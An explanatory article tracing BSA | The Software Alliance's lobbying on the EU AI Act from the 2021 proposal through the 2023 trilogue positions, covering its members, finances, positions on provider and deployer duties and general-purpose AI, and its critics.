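# BSA's lobbying on the EU AI Act, from proposal to adoption (2021–2024)

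## BSA, its members and the law proposed in April 2021

BSA | The Software Alliance is a trade association of companies that sell software to other organisations. From April 2021 to spring 2024, it lobbied European Union institutions over the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI. BSA supported the law's basic design, a "risk-based approach" in which the strictness of the rules depends on how dangerous the use of AI is. Its main disagreements with the drafts were over whether duties should fall on the company that develops an AI system or the organisation that uses it, and whether AI that can serve many purposes needed separate rules.

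### The association

BSA started out fighting software piracy. A news item of October 1988, The Boston Globe's *Business Firms Unite* (1988), names the six companies that founded what was then the Business Software Association: Aldus, Ashton-Tate, Autodesk, Lotus, Microsoft and WordPerfect. They wanted to combat piracy abroad, strengthen intellectual property protection and bring down trade barriers. The group went by "BSA | The Software Alliance" throughout the AI Act campaign and returned to an older name, Business Software Alliance, in January 2025. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, explained in the announcement by BSA (2025) that the change would clarify its commitment to "enterprise software", meaning programs made for companies and public bodies. (The announcement puts the founding in 1998. That is evidently a slip, since the group's US tax return, BSA's *Form 990*, has 1988, as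 does the Globe.)

BSA listed 31 members in its August 2021 position paper on the AI Act. They included Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce, as well as Workday and ServiceNow, whose products companies use to manage personnel and office workflows. Others sold design and engineering software (Adobe, Autodesk, Siemens Industry Software), security (McAfee, Okta, Trend Micro) or tools for office communication (Slack, Zoom). Intel was the main chip maker on the list. Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple were not listed, so BSA's positions in this period are those of business-software firms rather than the large technology companies as a group.

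Such firms often hold more than one position in the AI value chain, the series of companies that build, supply, adapt and deploy an AI system. If a company like Workday builds a tool that ranks job applicants, it is the developer, and an employer that uses the tool on its own applicants is the deployer. Many chains are longer. For example, a cloud company offers a model that analyses text, a second firm builds the model into a product for managing customer relations, and a bank buys the product. A BSA member could be the first or second firm in that chain, and it may also be a deployer, since it hires staff and serves customers of its own. BSA added that developers often tailor AI sold between businesses to a particular customer, so the developer alone does not determine how the system will operate.

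The 2021 proposal called the developer of an AI system a "provider" and the organisation deploying it a "user". BSA preferred "developer" and "deployer", and the adopted law uses "provider" and "deployer". The line between the two roles mattered commercially because the provider's duties fell mostly on BSA's members and the deployer's mostly on their customers. The members' interests also differed. A firm that builds on another company's model benefits if the model's maker has to document and test it, while the maker bears the cost.

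### Staff and money

Thomas Boué, BSA's Director General of Policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, was its main public voice on the Act in Brussels. He had previously represented technology clients before the EU institutions as a consultant at the public relations firm Weber Shandwick, according to a BSA staff profile, *Director General, Policy — EMEA*. Before that, he lobbied the institutions for the Paris Chamber of Commerce and Industry, according to a second BSA profile, *Thomas Boué*. Matteo Quattrocchi, then Senior Manager for policy in the same region, was the contact for the August 2021 paper, which gives BSA's number in the EU's register of lobbyists as 75039383277-48.

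BSA's US tax return for the year to September 2024, which covers the end of the negotiations and the final votes, gives the clearest view of its finances during the campaign. BSA reported total revenue of $29.3 million, including $16.2 million from membership dues and $10.2 million from settlements. The settlements reflect its long-standing work enforcing software licences. That year it directed about 3,200 enforcement actions against companies using unlicensed software. In Europe it had one office and four employees, agents or contractors, and it spent about $3.9 million there on enforcement, public relations and policy combined. It also paid TB Technology, a Brussels contractor, $458,232 for policy work. The return does not break down spending by law, so the amount BSA spent on the AI Act cannot be determined from these figures.

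In its entry in Germany's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), BSA declared membership fees of between €24.14 million and €24.15 million for the year to September 2025. It named Microsoft as the only member that paid more than 10% of the total. An equal share among the 48 members BSA had in June 2024 would have been about 2%, so Microsoft paid roughly five times that or more. These figures cover a year that began after the AI Act entered into force, so they do not show what Microsoft paid while BSA was lobbying on the Act.

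The €24.1 million figure may be wrong. BSA's tax return for the year to September 2023 shows programme revenue of $24,147,028, which falls inside the register's €10,000-wide bracket if the currency is ignored. BSA attached the same return to the German entry as its annual accounts. Somebody probably copied a dollar figure from an earlier year into a field for euros. If so, the figure covers settlements as well as dues, and members paid considerably less than €24 million. This need not affect the statement about Microsoft's share, but it would change the amount that the 10% represents.

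An earlier version of the entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), dates from the middle of the campaign. BSA had 45 members by then. It declared between €120,001 and €130,000 in lobbying costs for the year to September 2022 and named Boué as the only employee who lobbied directly. Those costs cover lobbying of the German parliament and federal government, not lobbying in Brussels.

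BSA's members also lobby separately. Microsoft declared EU lobbying costs of €7 million to just under €8 million for the year to June 2024, according to LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* (2024), which republishes data from the EU's register. That money is separate from anything Microsoft paid to BSA. Microsoft's own lobbying makes it harder to trace a change in the law to BSA rather than to the company. Critics later raised concerns about Microsoft's relationship with BSA.

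### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft ran to 85 articles and nine annexes, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, which advises large technology companies. It defined AI broadly, covering machine learning, systems based on logic or stored knowledge, and a range of statistical and search methods. The draft applied to systems sold or used in the EU, and to systems elsewhere if somebody used their output in the EU. A supplier might not know about such use or be able to control it.

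The Commission sorted AI by risk. It proposed to ban a few practices: manipulating people by subliminal means or exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, where physical or psychological harm was likely; "social scoring" by public authorities; and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. Most of the text applied to the next tier, high-risk systems. A third tier faced only transparency requirements. For example, people had to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who published a realistic fake video had to disclose that it was fake. All other AI, which the Commission expected to be the great majority, faced no new obligations.

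A system could be high-risk by either of two routes. The first ran through existing product law: the system was a product, or the safety component of a product, such as a machine, a toy, a lift or a medical device, that already had to pass an outside safety check. The second was a list of uses in Annex III of the proposal, under eight headings:

- biometric identification and categorisation of people
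- management and operation of critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
- access to essential private and public services, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- administration of justice and democratic processes

The annex listed specific uses under each heading, and any system intended for one of them was automatically high-risk. The Commission could add uses under the same headings if they posed at least as great a risk as those already listed. It could do this by delegated act, a faster procedure than ordinary legislation. The employment heading was the most immediate concern for sellers of business software because it covered recruitment, promotion and task allocation.

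The proposal placed most of the obligations on the provider. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to set up risk management and quality management, meet standards for the data used in training and testing, and write technical documentation and instructions for users. It had to design the system to keep records, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The system then had to pass a conformity assessment, which checked it against these requirements. The provider could carry out the assessment itself for most of the uses in Annex III, but in some cases an outside body had to do it. The provider then had to sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark, which also appears on electrical goods and toys, and register certain systems in a public database. After the sale, it had to monitor the system, correct faults, report serious incidents, and keep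 certain documents for ten years.

Users had far fewer obligations. They had to follow the provider's instructions and use them to monitor the system. If they saw certain risks or malfunctions, they had to inform the provider or distributor and stop using the system. Inside Privacy put the cost of compliance and verification at around 10% of a high-risk system's value, and fines at 2–6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, depending on the violation.

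The proposal, published nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, contained no specific rules for general-purpose AI. It was designed for systems built for a known use. Whether a system was high-risk under Annex III depended on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider had specified, but a model that can summarise, classify and write text has no single intended purpose.

A bank might take such a model and adapt it to score loan applicants, which is a high-risk use. Article 28 of the draft passed the provider's duties to another company if that company put its own name on a high-risk system, changed the system's intended purpose or modified it substantially. But the article was written for systems that were already high-risk, and the bank had started from one that was not. The bank was arguably a provider anyway, under the general definition, because it had put a new system into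 service. BSA thought one of the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) supported that reading, but that the articles left the matter unclear. It worried that the model's developer might become subject to the high-risk rules retroactively because of something a customer did. The draft left the bank's duties as uncertain as the developer's.

### The legislative path and BSA's first statement

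A Commission proposal becomes law only when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agree on the same text. Each first settles its own position. They then negotiate in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues. For the AI Act the main dates were these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its position, known as a general approach.
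- 14 June 2023: the Parliament adopts its position, and trilogues begin.
- 8 December 2023: negotiators reach a political agreement.
- 13 March 2024: the Parliament approves the final text.
- 21 May 2024: the Council gives the final approval.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force, with most duties applying only later.

BSA responded within hours of the proposal's publication. In the statement (BSA, 2021), Boué welcomed the focus on high-risk uses as "a sound approach and one that BSA has consistently advocated for". He asked EU policymakers to work with international partners rather than draft the law in isolation, and to involve a broad range of stakeholders in both drafting and implementation. The statement also referred readers to *AI for Europe*, a policy paper that BSA had published before the proposal.

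It did not ask for changes to any particular article or mention general-purpose AI. Boué called trust in AI "a shared responsibility", meaning one shared among governments, companies and civil society. He did not yet distinguish between the companies that develop AI and the organisations that deploy it, a division that would occupy BSA for the next three years.

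## What BSA asked for in August 2021

In April 2021, Boué had called trust in AI a shared responsibility without saying how the companies involved should share it. BSA explained how in a seven-page position paper, which a notice on its website dates to 6 August 2021 (*EU*, 2021). The paper's four recommendations cover the scope of the law, the requirements for high-risk systems, the division of responsibility between providers and users, and enforcement.

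When BSA announced an earlier policy paper on 17 December 2020, it wanted an in-depth study of how existing EU law applied to AI before anyone considered new legislation (BSA, 2020). By August 2021, it was instead asking for changes to particular articles of the proposed Act. It seldom proposed replacement wording, so the exact effect of some requests is hard to determine.

### Scope

Article 3(1) of the European Commission's proposal based its broad definition of AI on the techniques in Annex I: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. BSA wanted a narrower definition because the last two categories could cover software that people do not always classify as AI. It also wanted the definition to exclude tools that developers use to build AI but that are not AI themselves.

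The complaint about (c) was fair because, read literally, (c) covered a sales forecast that an analyst makes with a standard regression. But counting as AI had few consequences under the draft unless the system was also high-risk, so the definition mattered mainly for simple software in sensitive uses. For example, a program that rejects job applicants by fixed rules probably fell under (b). A narrower definition might have excluded it from the Act, although a wrong rejection harms an applicant just as much when the software is simple. BSA did not discuss such cases.

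BSA also thought that some entries in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, should describe specific scenarios rather than whole sectors. It asked legislators to review the list against Article 7(2), which set out what the Commission had to consider before adding a use, and to treat harm that a system had already caused as "a guiding criterion". The draft had eight criteria, including the imbalance of power between a system's user and the people it affects. Past harm was part of one criterion, which also counted "significant concerns" that harm might follow. Giving past harm more weight would favour new kinds of system, which have no record of harm yet.

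BSA's example came from the employment heading. "Task allocation" could cover software that routes phone calls, including "predictive behavioral routing", which uses predicted behaviour to pair callers with agents. BSA said such software poses no risk to health or fundamental rights. That is convincing for a program that passes each call to the next free agent, but less so for predictive routing, which may draw on records of each agent's performance and may affect who gets the calls that earn a bonus. The same entry in Annex III also covered monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. BSA's example did not apply to the screening of job applications, which the annex listed separately.

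BSA also made three smaller requests about later changes to the annexes and to AI systems. It wanted the Commission to consult broadly, including with industry, before expanding the annexes, and it wanted time to comply for any newly covered systems. It also wanted a clear threshold for when an updated system needs a new assessment. Article 43(4) required one after any "substantial modification", but exempted changes to a self-learning system if the provider had specified them in advance.

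### Requirements for high-risk systems

BSA argued that AI is closer to a service than to a traditional product, and that the Commission had relied too heavily on product safety law. The draft set the same requirements for systems that could endanger safety and those that could violate fundamental rights. Whether a system violates rights depends heavily on how it is used, so BSA doubted that product-style requirements and checks would protect those rights.

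BSA said two provisions might be impossible to meet. Article 10(3) required training, validation and testing data to be "free of errors and complete". Article 14(4)(a) required that the people overseeing a system be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. The first objection was strong, since hardly any large dataset is free of errors. Recital 44 of the European Commission's draft asked only that data be "sufficiently" good for the system's purpose, but the article had no such qualification, and a recital cannot override an article. Article 71(3) also put breaches of Article 10 in the highest bracket of fines, alongside the banned practices: up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The objection to Article 14 was weaker, because the requirement applied only "as appropriate to the circumstances".

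BSA was less clear about what it wanted instead. It asked in one place for obligations that were "process and transparency-oriented" and in another for a focus on "process and outcome". A process rule might require a company to follow and document a procedure for finding bias, while an outcome rule might require a hiring tool to make about as many mistakes with women as with men. Article 10(2) already contained process duties, such as examining data for bias and identifying gaps. *AI for Europe*, BSA's December 2020 policy paper, offers the best clue to what else it had in mind: an "impact assessment" in which developers and deployers document the risks they have found and the steps they have taken. Such a record would help a regulator follow a company's reasoning, but it would not set a minimum quality for the data.

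Other requests were modest drafting fixes. Article 9 required providers to manage "known and foreseeable risks" without specifying which kinds, so it could in theory cover financial losses or delays in development. BSA wanted to limit it to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as in the rest of the Act. It also wanted "safety component" in Article 6(1) to have the same meaning as in the product laws listed in Annex II.

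BSA strongly supported keeping self-assessment, which Article 43(2) prescribed for every heading in Annex III except biometrics. In recital 64, the European Commission explained that it was limiting the role of professional certifiers "at least in an initial phase" because they had more experience with product safety and the risks of these systems were of a different kind. Article 43(6) allowed the Commission to require outside assessment later. BSA's position was in some tension with its earlier argument that conformity assessment works poorly for fundamental rights, because if that is true, assessment by the provider alone offers even less assurance.

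The last request in this group was that the Act include an explicit legal basis for using sensitive data to monitor bias. To find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, for example, its developer usually needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, specially protects. Article 10(5) of the proposal already let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose where strictly necessary and with safeguards, but Recital 41 warned against reading the Act as a legal ground for processing personal data. An explicit basis would have removed the doubt. It might also have gone further than Article 10(5), since BSA referred to bias in "AI systems and datasets" without limiting the request to high-risk systems.

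### Enforcement

The draft left enforcement largely to national authorities. Article 59 gave each country a single supervisory authority by default, but Article 63 put financial supervisors in charge of banks' systems and let data protection authorities oversee some police and migration systems. BSA feared that authorities with overlapping powers, sometimes in different countries, would rush to claim cases on a "first-come-first-judge basis". It wanted the law to define each body's powers clearly. It also wanted every country to use its existing national accreditation body to approve the outside assessors, as Article 30(2) already allowed.

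BSA's firmest objection was to Article 64(2), which gave market surveillance authorities access to a system's source code. BSA wanted this access removed altogether, and complained that the draft did not explain how authorities would justify a request, how a court might review it or how a company could seek a remedy. The complaint was partly right, since the article contained no appeal procedure. But the article did require a "reasoned request" and allowed access only where necessary to assess whether a system met the requirements, and Article 70 obliged authorities to protect trade secrets, "including source code". Without Article 64(2), an authority would still have had the documentation and, under Article 64(1), full access to the provider's training and testing data.

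BSA also asked for the European Artificial Intelligence Board to include a standing expert group. Under Article 57 of the proposal, the Board would consist of national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, chaired by the Commission, and could invite outside experts. BSA wanted the group to be modelled on the 52-member High-Level Expert Group that had advised the Commission on AI ethics, but with a broader membership. BSA said this would represent "all AI stakeholders", which would include the companies the Act regulated. Under Article 58, the Board would advise on technical standards and on guidelines for setting fines, so those companies would have taken part in discussions of the fines they could face.

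### Who should be responsible

BSA's paper devotes more space to the division of responsibility than to any other subject. Its central principle was that each obligation, with any liability attached to it, should fall on whoever is "best positioned to both identify and efficiently mitigate the risk of harm". BSA pointed out that the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published fourteen months before the proposal, had already used a similar principle. *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper*, a summary by the Irish think tank IIEA, gives an example that suited BSA, in which the best-placed actor may be the business that operates a system rather than its original designer. A law-firm summary on JD Supra emphasizes instead that the Commission wanted to distribute obligations among developers, distributors, service providers and even users, and to assign each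 one to the actors best placed to deal with the risk.

In December 2020, BSA had suggested dividing responsibilities between AI developers and deployers on the model of the GDPR. Under that law, the "controller" decides why and how to process personal data and has the main responsibility, while the "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. In BSA's adaptation, a bank that uses an AI tool to score borrowers would generally be the controller and the tool's developer the processor. BSA thought developers were often better placed to describe what a system can and cannot do. Deployers would typically assess its effects in context and tell people that they were dealing with AI. Businesses could also allocate these responsibilities by contract.

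In its August paper, BSA did not repeat the comparison or the request about contracts, but it kept the idea behind the comparison. It wrote that the greatest responsibility should lie with the entity that determines the "purposes and means" by which a model is trained or used. This test can give a different answer from the "best positioned" principle. Suppose a model ranks women's applications lower because of patterns in its training text. The company that trained the model is probably best placed to find and reduce that bias, but a customer chose to use the model for hiring. The "purposes and means" test is ambiguous here, because one company determined how to train the model and the other determined how to use it.

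BSA's main amendment would have expanded Article 28, the rule on when another company takes over as provider. A user or other third party would have become the provider if it used, trained or modified a general-purpose system in a way that made it high-risk. This would have included training an existing system further or building on a general-purpose tool through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The developer of the general-purpose AI would not have counted as a provider, because it had not originally and specifically built the AI for a high-risk use.

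BSA's main argument for the exemption was that developers often build general-purpose AI before they know what market it will serve, and may be unable to tell whether a customer is using it in a high-risk way. BSA also said the draft seemed to leave these developers two options: meet all the requirements whatever the use, or contractually forbid customers from using the AI in the areas the Act covered. The first argument is persuasive, at least where the developer has no contact with the final user. The second overstates the problem, because Annex III classified systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, and a developer that specified no listed purpose probably had no high-risk duties.

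The exemption also went further than the principle that duties should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with each risk. That principle would divide duties between the model's developer and its customer, but BSA's change to Article 28 would give the customer the whole role of provider. BSA also asked to extend the exemption to suppliers of software tools and components, pre-trained models, data and network services. It took this list almost word for word from recital 60, in which the Commission said these suppliers should cooperate with providers and users to help them comply. BSA cited the recital to support its case but did not ask for a binding duty to cooperate.

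Finally, BSA wanted users to do more to manage risk, though it did not list the additional duties. It also wanted a definition that separated organisations deploying AI from the individuals who end up using it.

### An example: screening CVs

Suppose a small software firm pays for access to another company's general-purpose language model. The firm uses it to build a tool that ranks CVs and sells the tool to employers under its own name. Annex III listed "screening or filtering applications", so the tool is high-risk. The duties would fall as follows:

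| Company | 2021 proposal | BSA's version |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Probably not a provider of a high-risk system. Recital 60 calls for cooperation with the firm, without a matching duty in the articles. | Expressly not a provider. No new duty to supply information. |
| Firm that builds the tool | Provider. Manages risk and quality, meets the data and security requirements, writes the documentation and instructions, assesses and registers the tool, monitors it after sale and reports serious incidents within 15 days. | Provider, with much the same duties but looser wording on data and human oversight. |
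| Employer | User. Follows the instructions, monitors the tool, keeps logs under its control, makes sure that data it controls is relevant, and stops using the tool after a serious incident. | Deployer, with a larger but unspecified part in managing risk. |

The firm's position hardly changes, because it was already the provider under Article 3, and recital 53 made clear that a provider need not have designed the system. The model developer benefits most, because it gains certainty.

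In a footnote, BSA counted companies that combine models into larger systems as "deployers", so both the firm and the employer would be deployers of the model. BSA's test of who defines the system's purpose and "determines its parameters" points to the firm as the provider, unless the employer sets the ranking criteria itself. The amendment would make more difference if the employer bought access to the model directly and instructed it to rank applicants. The draft's Article 28 did not clearly cover that case. Under BSA's version, the employer would clearly be the provider and have all the obligations in the middle row of the table.

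The firm could do much of the work without help. It could build in logging, write instructions and test the tool, for example by submitting identical CVs under men's and women's names and comparing the rankings. For other duties it would need information that only the model's developer has:

- Article 10 covered the collection and preparation of training data and its examination for bias. The firm can do this for data it adds, but not for the text that the developer used to train the model.
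- Annex IV required technical documentation to describe the training data's origin and cleaning, where relevant, and the computing resources used for training. It anticipated bought-in models, since it also asked how the provider had used or modified "pre-trained systems" from third parties, but it did not say how the provider would get the details.
- Article 15 required protection against attacks such as manipulation of the training data. The firm could look for suspicious outputs but could not inspect the data.
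- Articles 43 and 61 required a new assessment after a substantial modification and continued monitoring after sale. If the developer updates the model, the tool may begin to rank people differently, and the firm may not know why unless the developer tells it.

BSA's reasoning supports placing a duty on the developer here. BSA had acknowledged in 2020 that developers often know a system's capabilities and limitations best, and the developer is the only company in this chain that knows how it trained the model. The exemption included no such duty, and critics later objected to leaving out the developers of general-purpose AI. A contract might impose one, but a small firm may lack the bargaining power to make a large supplier disclose its training data. Under Article 48(4), the firm would still take responsibility for the whole tool, including the parts it could not examine, when it drew up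 the declaration of conformity.

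## The campaign over general-purpose AI, 2022–2023

On 30 November 2021, after BSA had published its paper in August, Slovenia presented a Council draft containing something close to the exemption BSA wanted for developers of general-purpose AI. Slovenia then held the Council's rotating presidency. Under Article 52a of the draft, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. A company that used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider.

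The next presidency, France's, deleted the exemption in Article 52a in May 2022, according to *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), a note by Open Future, a think tank that followed the drafts. From then until the end of 2023, BSA argued against texts that gave developers duties of their own.

### The French and Czech drafts

The French text of 13 May 2022, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), covered general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. Providers would have to manage risks, meet the standards for training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the systems suitably accurate and secure. They would also assess their own compliance and keep the documentation for ten years, but would be exempt from the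 requirements on record-keeping, human oversight and quality management. Because general-purpose systems have no single intended purpose, providers would have to consider possible high-risk uses wherever the Act referred to an intended purpose.

Small and medium-sized firms were exempt. Other providers were also exempt if they excluded high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse, but they had to act against any "statistically significant trends of market misuse" they later learned of.

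Providers without an exemption also had to cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on their AI and give them the information they needed to comply. BSA's 2021 amendments had not included this duty.

At a Council meeting on 17 May, some member states welcomed the French text and others said general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation", according to minutes cited in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). The Commission, which had at first seen no need even to define general-purpose AI, now supported including it in the regulation.

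The Czech Republic took over the presidency in July and produced a softer version on 23 September. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) explains that the main change was to stop the requirements from applying directly. The Commission would first have to adopt implementing acts, which are detailed rules for applying a law, and base them on an impact assessment that considered technical feasibility. National officials were due to discuss the text on 29 September, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action* (2022).

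### The statement of September 2022

Two days before that meeting, BSA and nine other industry associations urged the EU institutions to "reject the recent proposals on General Purpose AI". Bordelon (2022), in *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"*, reported that they were warning against the Czech proposal. In its announcement, BSA (2022) listed four harms that would follow from including general-purpose AI. It would:

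- abandon the principle of regulating AI by risk
- burden low-risk AI with duties that were "virtually impossible" to meet and would apply retroactively
- do serious damage to European open-source projects
- slow down innovation, the adoption of AI and Europe's move to digital technology

On the first point, the associations argued that the Act would regulate "a whole technology regardless of its risk classification". That was an overstatement, because a provider could avoid regulation by excluding high-risk uses. But "may be used" is a very broad test, because almost any system that can read and sort text may be used to rank job applicants, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

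The associations illustrated the second harm with an example, reported by the news site Tech Monitor, of a developer that makes a customisable tool for extracting information from documents, anything from university transcripts to government forms. The developer would have to assess the risks in advance for many sectors and then monitor the tool in operation, and this monitoring might conflict with the GDPR if customers used the tool on personal data. This is a good argument against the French text, which required the developer to consider every possible high-risk use. It is weaker against the Czech text, because nobody could know in September 2022 whether the obligations would be impossible to meet. The Commission had not yet written the implementing acts, and it would have to consider technical feasibility when it did.

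Adam Leon Smith of the firm Dragonfly, who represented UK industry in the EU's AI standards group, told Tech Monitor that developers could easily avoid the obligations by adding "an extra line or two" to their documentation to exclude high-risk uses. That would work for a developer with no interest in customers who had such uses. But the maker of the document tool would lose universities and public agencies as customers, and it could hardly say in good faith that it did not expect them to use a tool for reading transcripts and government forms. BSA members that sold personnel software faced the same problem. BSA had raised a similar dilemma in 2021.

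Leon Smith made the same point about open-source software, which usually comes with legal documentation anyway. The French definition expressly included open-source systems. Their developers could easily write an exclusion, but they might find it much harder to act on later misuse, since they cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. BSA's announcement gave no estimate for the fourth harm, the loss of uptake or innovation in Europe.

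The statement had no visible effect on the Council's text. According to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, the provisions on general-purpose AI did not change between late September and 6 December, when the Council adopted its general approach. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a side-by-side comparison of the institutions' positions, reproduces them. The Commission had to adopt the implementing acts within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. These acts could draw on all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those that the French text had left out, but had to adapt them to general-purpose AI. The duty to inform other providers remained, as did the opt-out for providers that excluded "all high-risk uses".

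BSA responded on 18 November, when the governments reached a political agreement on this position. In BSA's *EU AI Act Should Maintain High-Risk Approach to Advance Digital Transformation* (2022), Matteo Quattrocchi, by then its Director of Policy, asked for a clearer definition of high-risk AI but called the inclusion of general-purpose AI "more problematic". The Council had moved away from BSA's requests of August 2021 mainly on general-purpose AI, and had moved towards them on several other points. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), it had narrowed the definition of AI, made the data requirements more feasible and provided for a permanent stakeholder group under the AI Board.

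Attention then shifted to the Parliament. In early 2023, BSA joined thirteen other industry bodies, including the car makers' association ACEA and the retail association EuroCommerce, in a paper asking MEPs not to depart significantly from the Commission's proposal. Its principles, which Mangin lists in *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*, included a risk-based definition of "high-risk", a definition of AI in line with the OECD's work, a proper allocation of responsibilities along the value chain, and no overlap with other laws. By this account, the paper addressed the Act as a whole, and many of its signatories were more likely to use AI than to sell it.

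### The critics and BSA's reply

Schyns wrote *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence over EU policy. The report argues that large technology companies did not always lobby openly on general-purpose AI and sometimes worked through "affiliates that count Big Tech among their members". Its main example is BSA's September statement. Schyns says that Microsoft created BSA and mentions earlier accusations that BSA had acted for the company and sought out small firms to support the cause.

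Parts of the charge are weak. BSA put its name on the statement, issued a press release about it and published the list of signatories, so the statement itself was hardly covert. Microsoft was one of BSA's six founders, but Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple were not on its 2021 membership list, so "Big Tech" could mainly mean Microsoft.

But the position did suit Microsoft. In an open letter to the Czech presidency that autumn, quoted by Schyns, the company argued that general-purpose AI did not need separate rules in the Act. BSA members that built products on other companies' models would have gained from the duty to share information, but BSA asked the EU to reject that duty along with the rest, siding on this issue with the members that develop models. This fits Schyns's account, but it does not show that Microsoft dictated the position, since other members also sold AI that customers could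 adapt.

Schyns also cites Sebastiano Toffaletti, Secretary General of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms. Toffaletti said "Big Tech" had asked some firms in the Alliance's network to sign BSA's letter, and that the Alliance had advised them against it because it saw no benefit for them. Schyns does not name the firms or whoever approached them, so it is unclear whether BSA was behind the approaches. Asking small firms for support is a normal part of lobbying, and Toffaletti does not allege that the firms were unaware of who had organised the letter, which would have made the requests misleading.

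One signatory, Allied for Startups, did claim to speak for small companies. The network of start-up associations had Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta among its sponsors. It told Schyns that it consulted its member associations on all its positions and that many European start-ups would fall under the rules too. Its separate *Industry Statement on the Risks of GPAI Regulation for Startups* argued that special rules for general-purpose AI would leave start-ups unsure whether their products counted as risky.

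In 2022, three MEPs complained to the Parliament's president about "covert misleading ways" of influencing lawmakers. They had Allied for Startups in mind, among other groups. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* cites the complaint as if it concerned the AI Act. According to Schyns, it concerned the Digital Services Act and had received no public follow-up.

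The Alliance had a better argument about the substance. Small firms usually use large models through an API because they cannot afford to train their own. If all the duties fell on them, they would face the same problems as the maker of the CV-screening tool, and would also have to answer for risk management they had not carried out. The Alliance added that a few companies develop such models while potentially hundreds build on them, so it would be cheaper for the developer to do the shared work once. It asked that developers carry "a fair share of the burden", which would leave small firms responsible for their own products.

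In its reply, which Schyns prints, BSA said general-purpose AI "is used mainly in low-risk cases", so including it in the Act would create disproportionate obligations. BSA also said developers "large and small" would face requirements that were sometimes technically impossible to meet, and users would lose access to the tools. The reply did not address the relationship with Microsoft or the approaches to small firms.

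The claim about small developers seems inconsistent with the French draft, which exempted them. The warning about access is more convincing. A large developer might exclude high-risk uses to avoid the duties, and a small firm that wanted to build a hiring tool would then have to find another model. Under the Council's text, the exclusion also removed the developer's duty to share information, so a firm that went ahead anyway would get no help with compliance. But this problem supports removing the opt-out as much as it supports leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act.

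In April 2023, the researchers Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) made that case in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. They argued that many risks arise when a company develops a model, before anyone chooses a use for it. A model can absorb prejudice from its training text, or memorise phone numbers and medical documents and later reproduce them. These problems pass into every product built on the model, and the firms that make those products usually cannot inspect the training data. The paper called the Council's opt-out a "dangerous loophole" and compared it to privacy notices, which companies rely on though they rarely inform anyone. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, led the work with others. More than 50 people and organisations joined them, according to the institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from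 EU AI Act*.

The brief goes too far in saying that such harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself", since a firm that builds a CV tool can test its rankings for bias, filter what the model produces or choose another model. But the brief does expose a gap in BSA's main argument, which was that developers do not know how customers will use general-purpose AI. This is a good reason not to make developers assess the risks of every use, but they can document their training data, test for memorised personal details and describe a model's known weaknesses without knowing the use. The French draft had put both kinds of duty in one package, which BSA asked the EU to reject entirely.

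### Foundation models and the trilogues

Positions in the Parliament varied widely. Schyns reports that the Greens and the Left proposed treating any system with undetermined uses as high-risk, while an amendment from the conservative ECR group repeated wording from Slovenia's Article 52a. The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

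Article 28b of the Parliament's text regulated "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the definition, which covered models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The duties fell on the model's provider. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) points out that a company that only used the model had no duties under this article, though it might have some under the high-risk rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Union AI Amendments Approved* (2023) summarises the further duties on providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video. These providers had to be transparent, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use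 of copyrighted training data.

For BSA, the Parliament's text departed further from the risk-based approach than the Council's. The Council would have regulated systems that might end up in high-risk uses and left the details to the Commission, while the Parliament wrote duties into the law itself and applied them to models before they became part of any system. Both institutions now favoured some rules, so there was little chance of keeping general-purpose AI out of the Act altogether.

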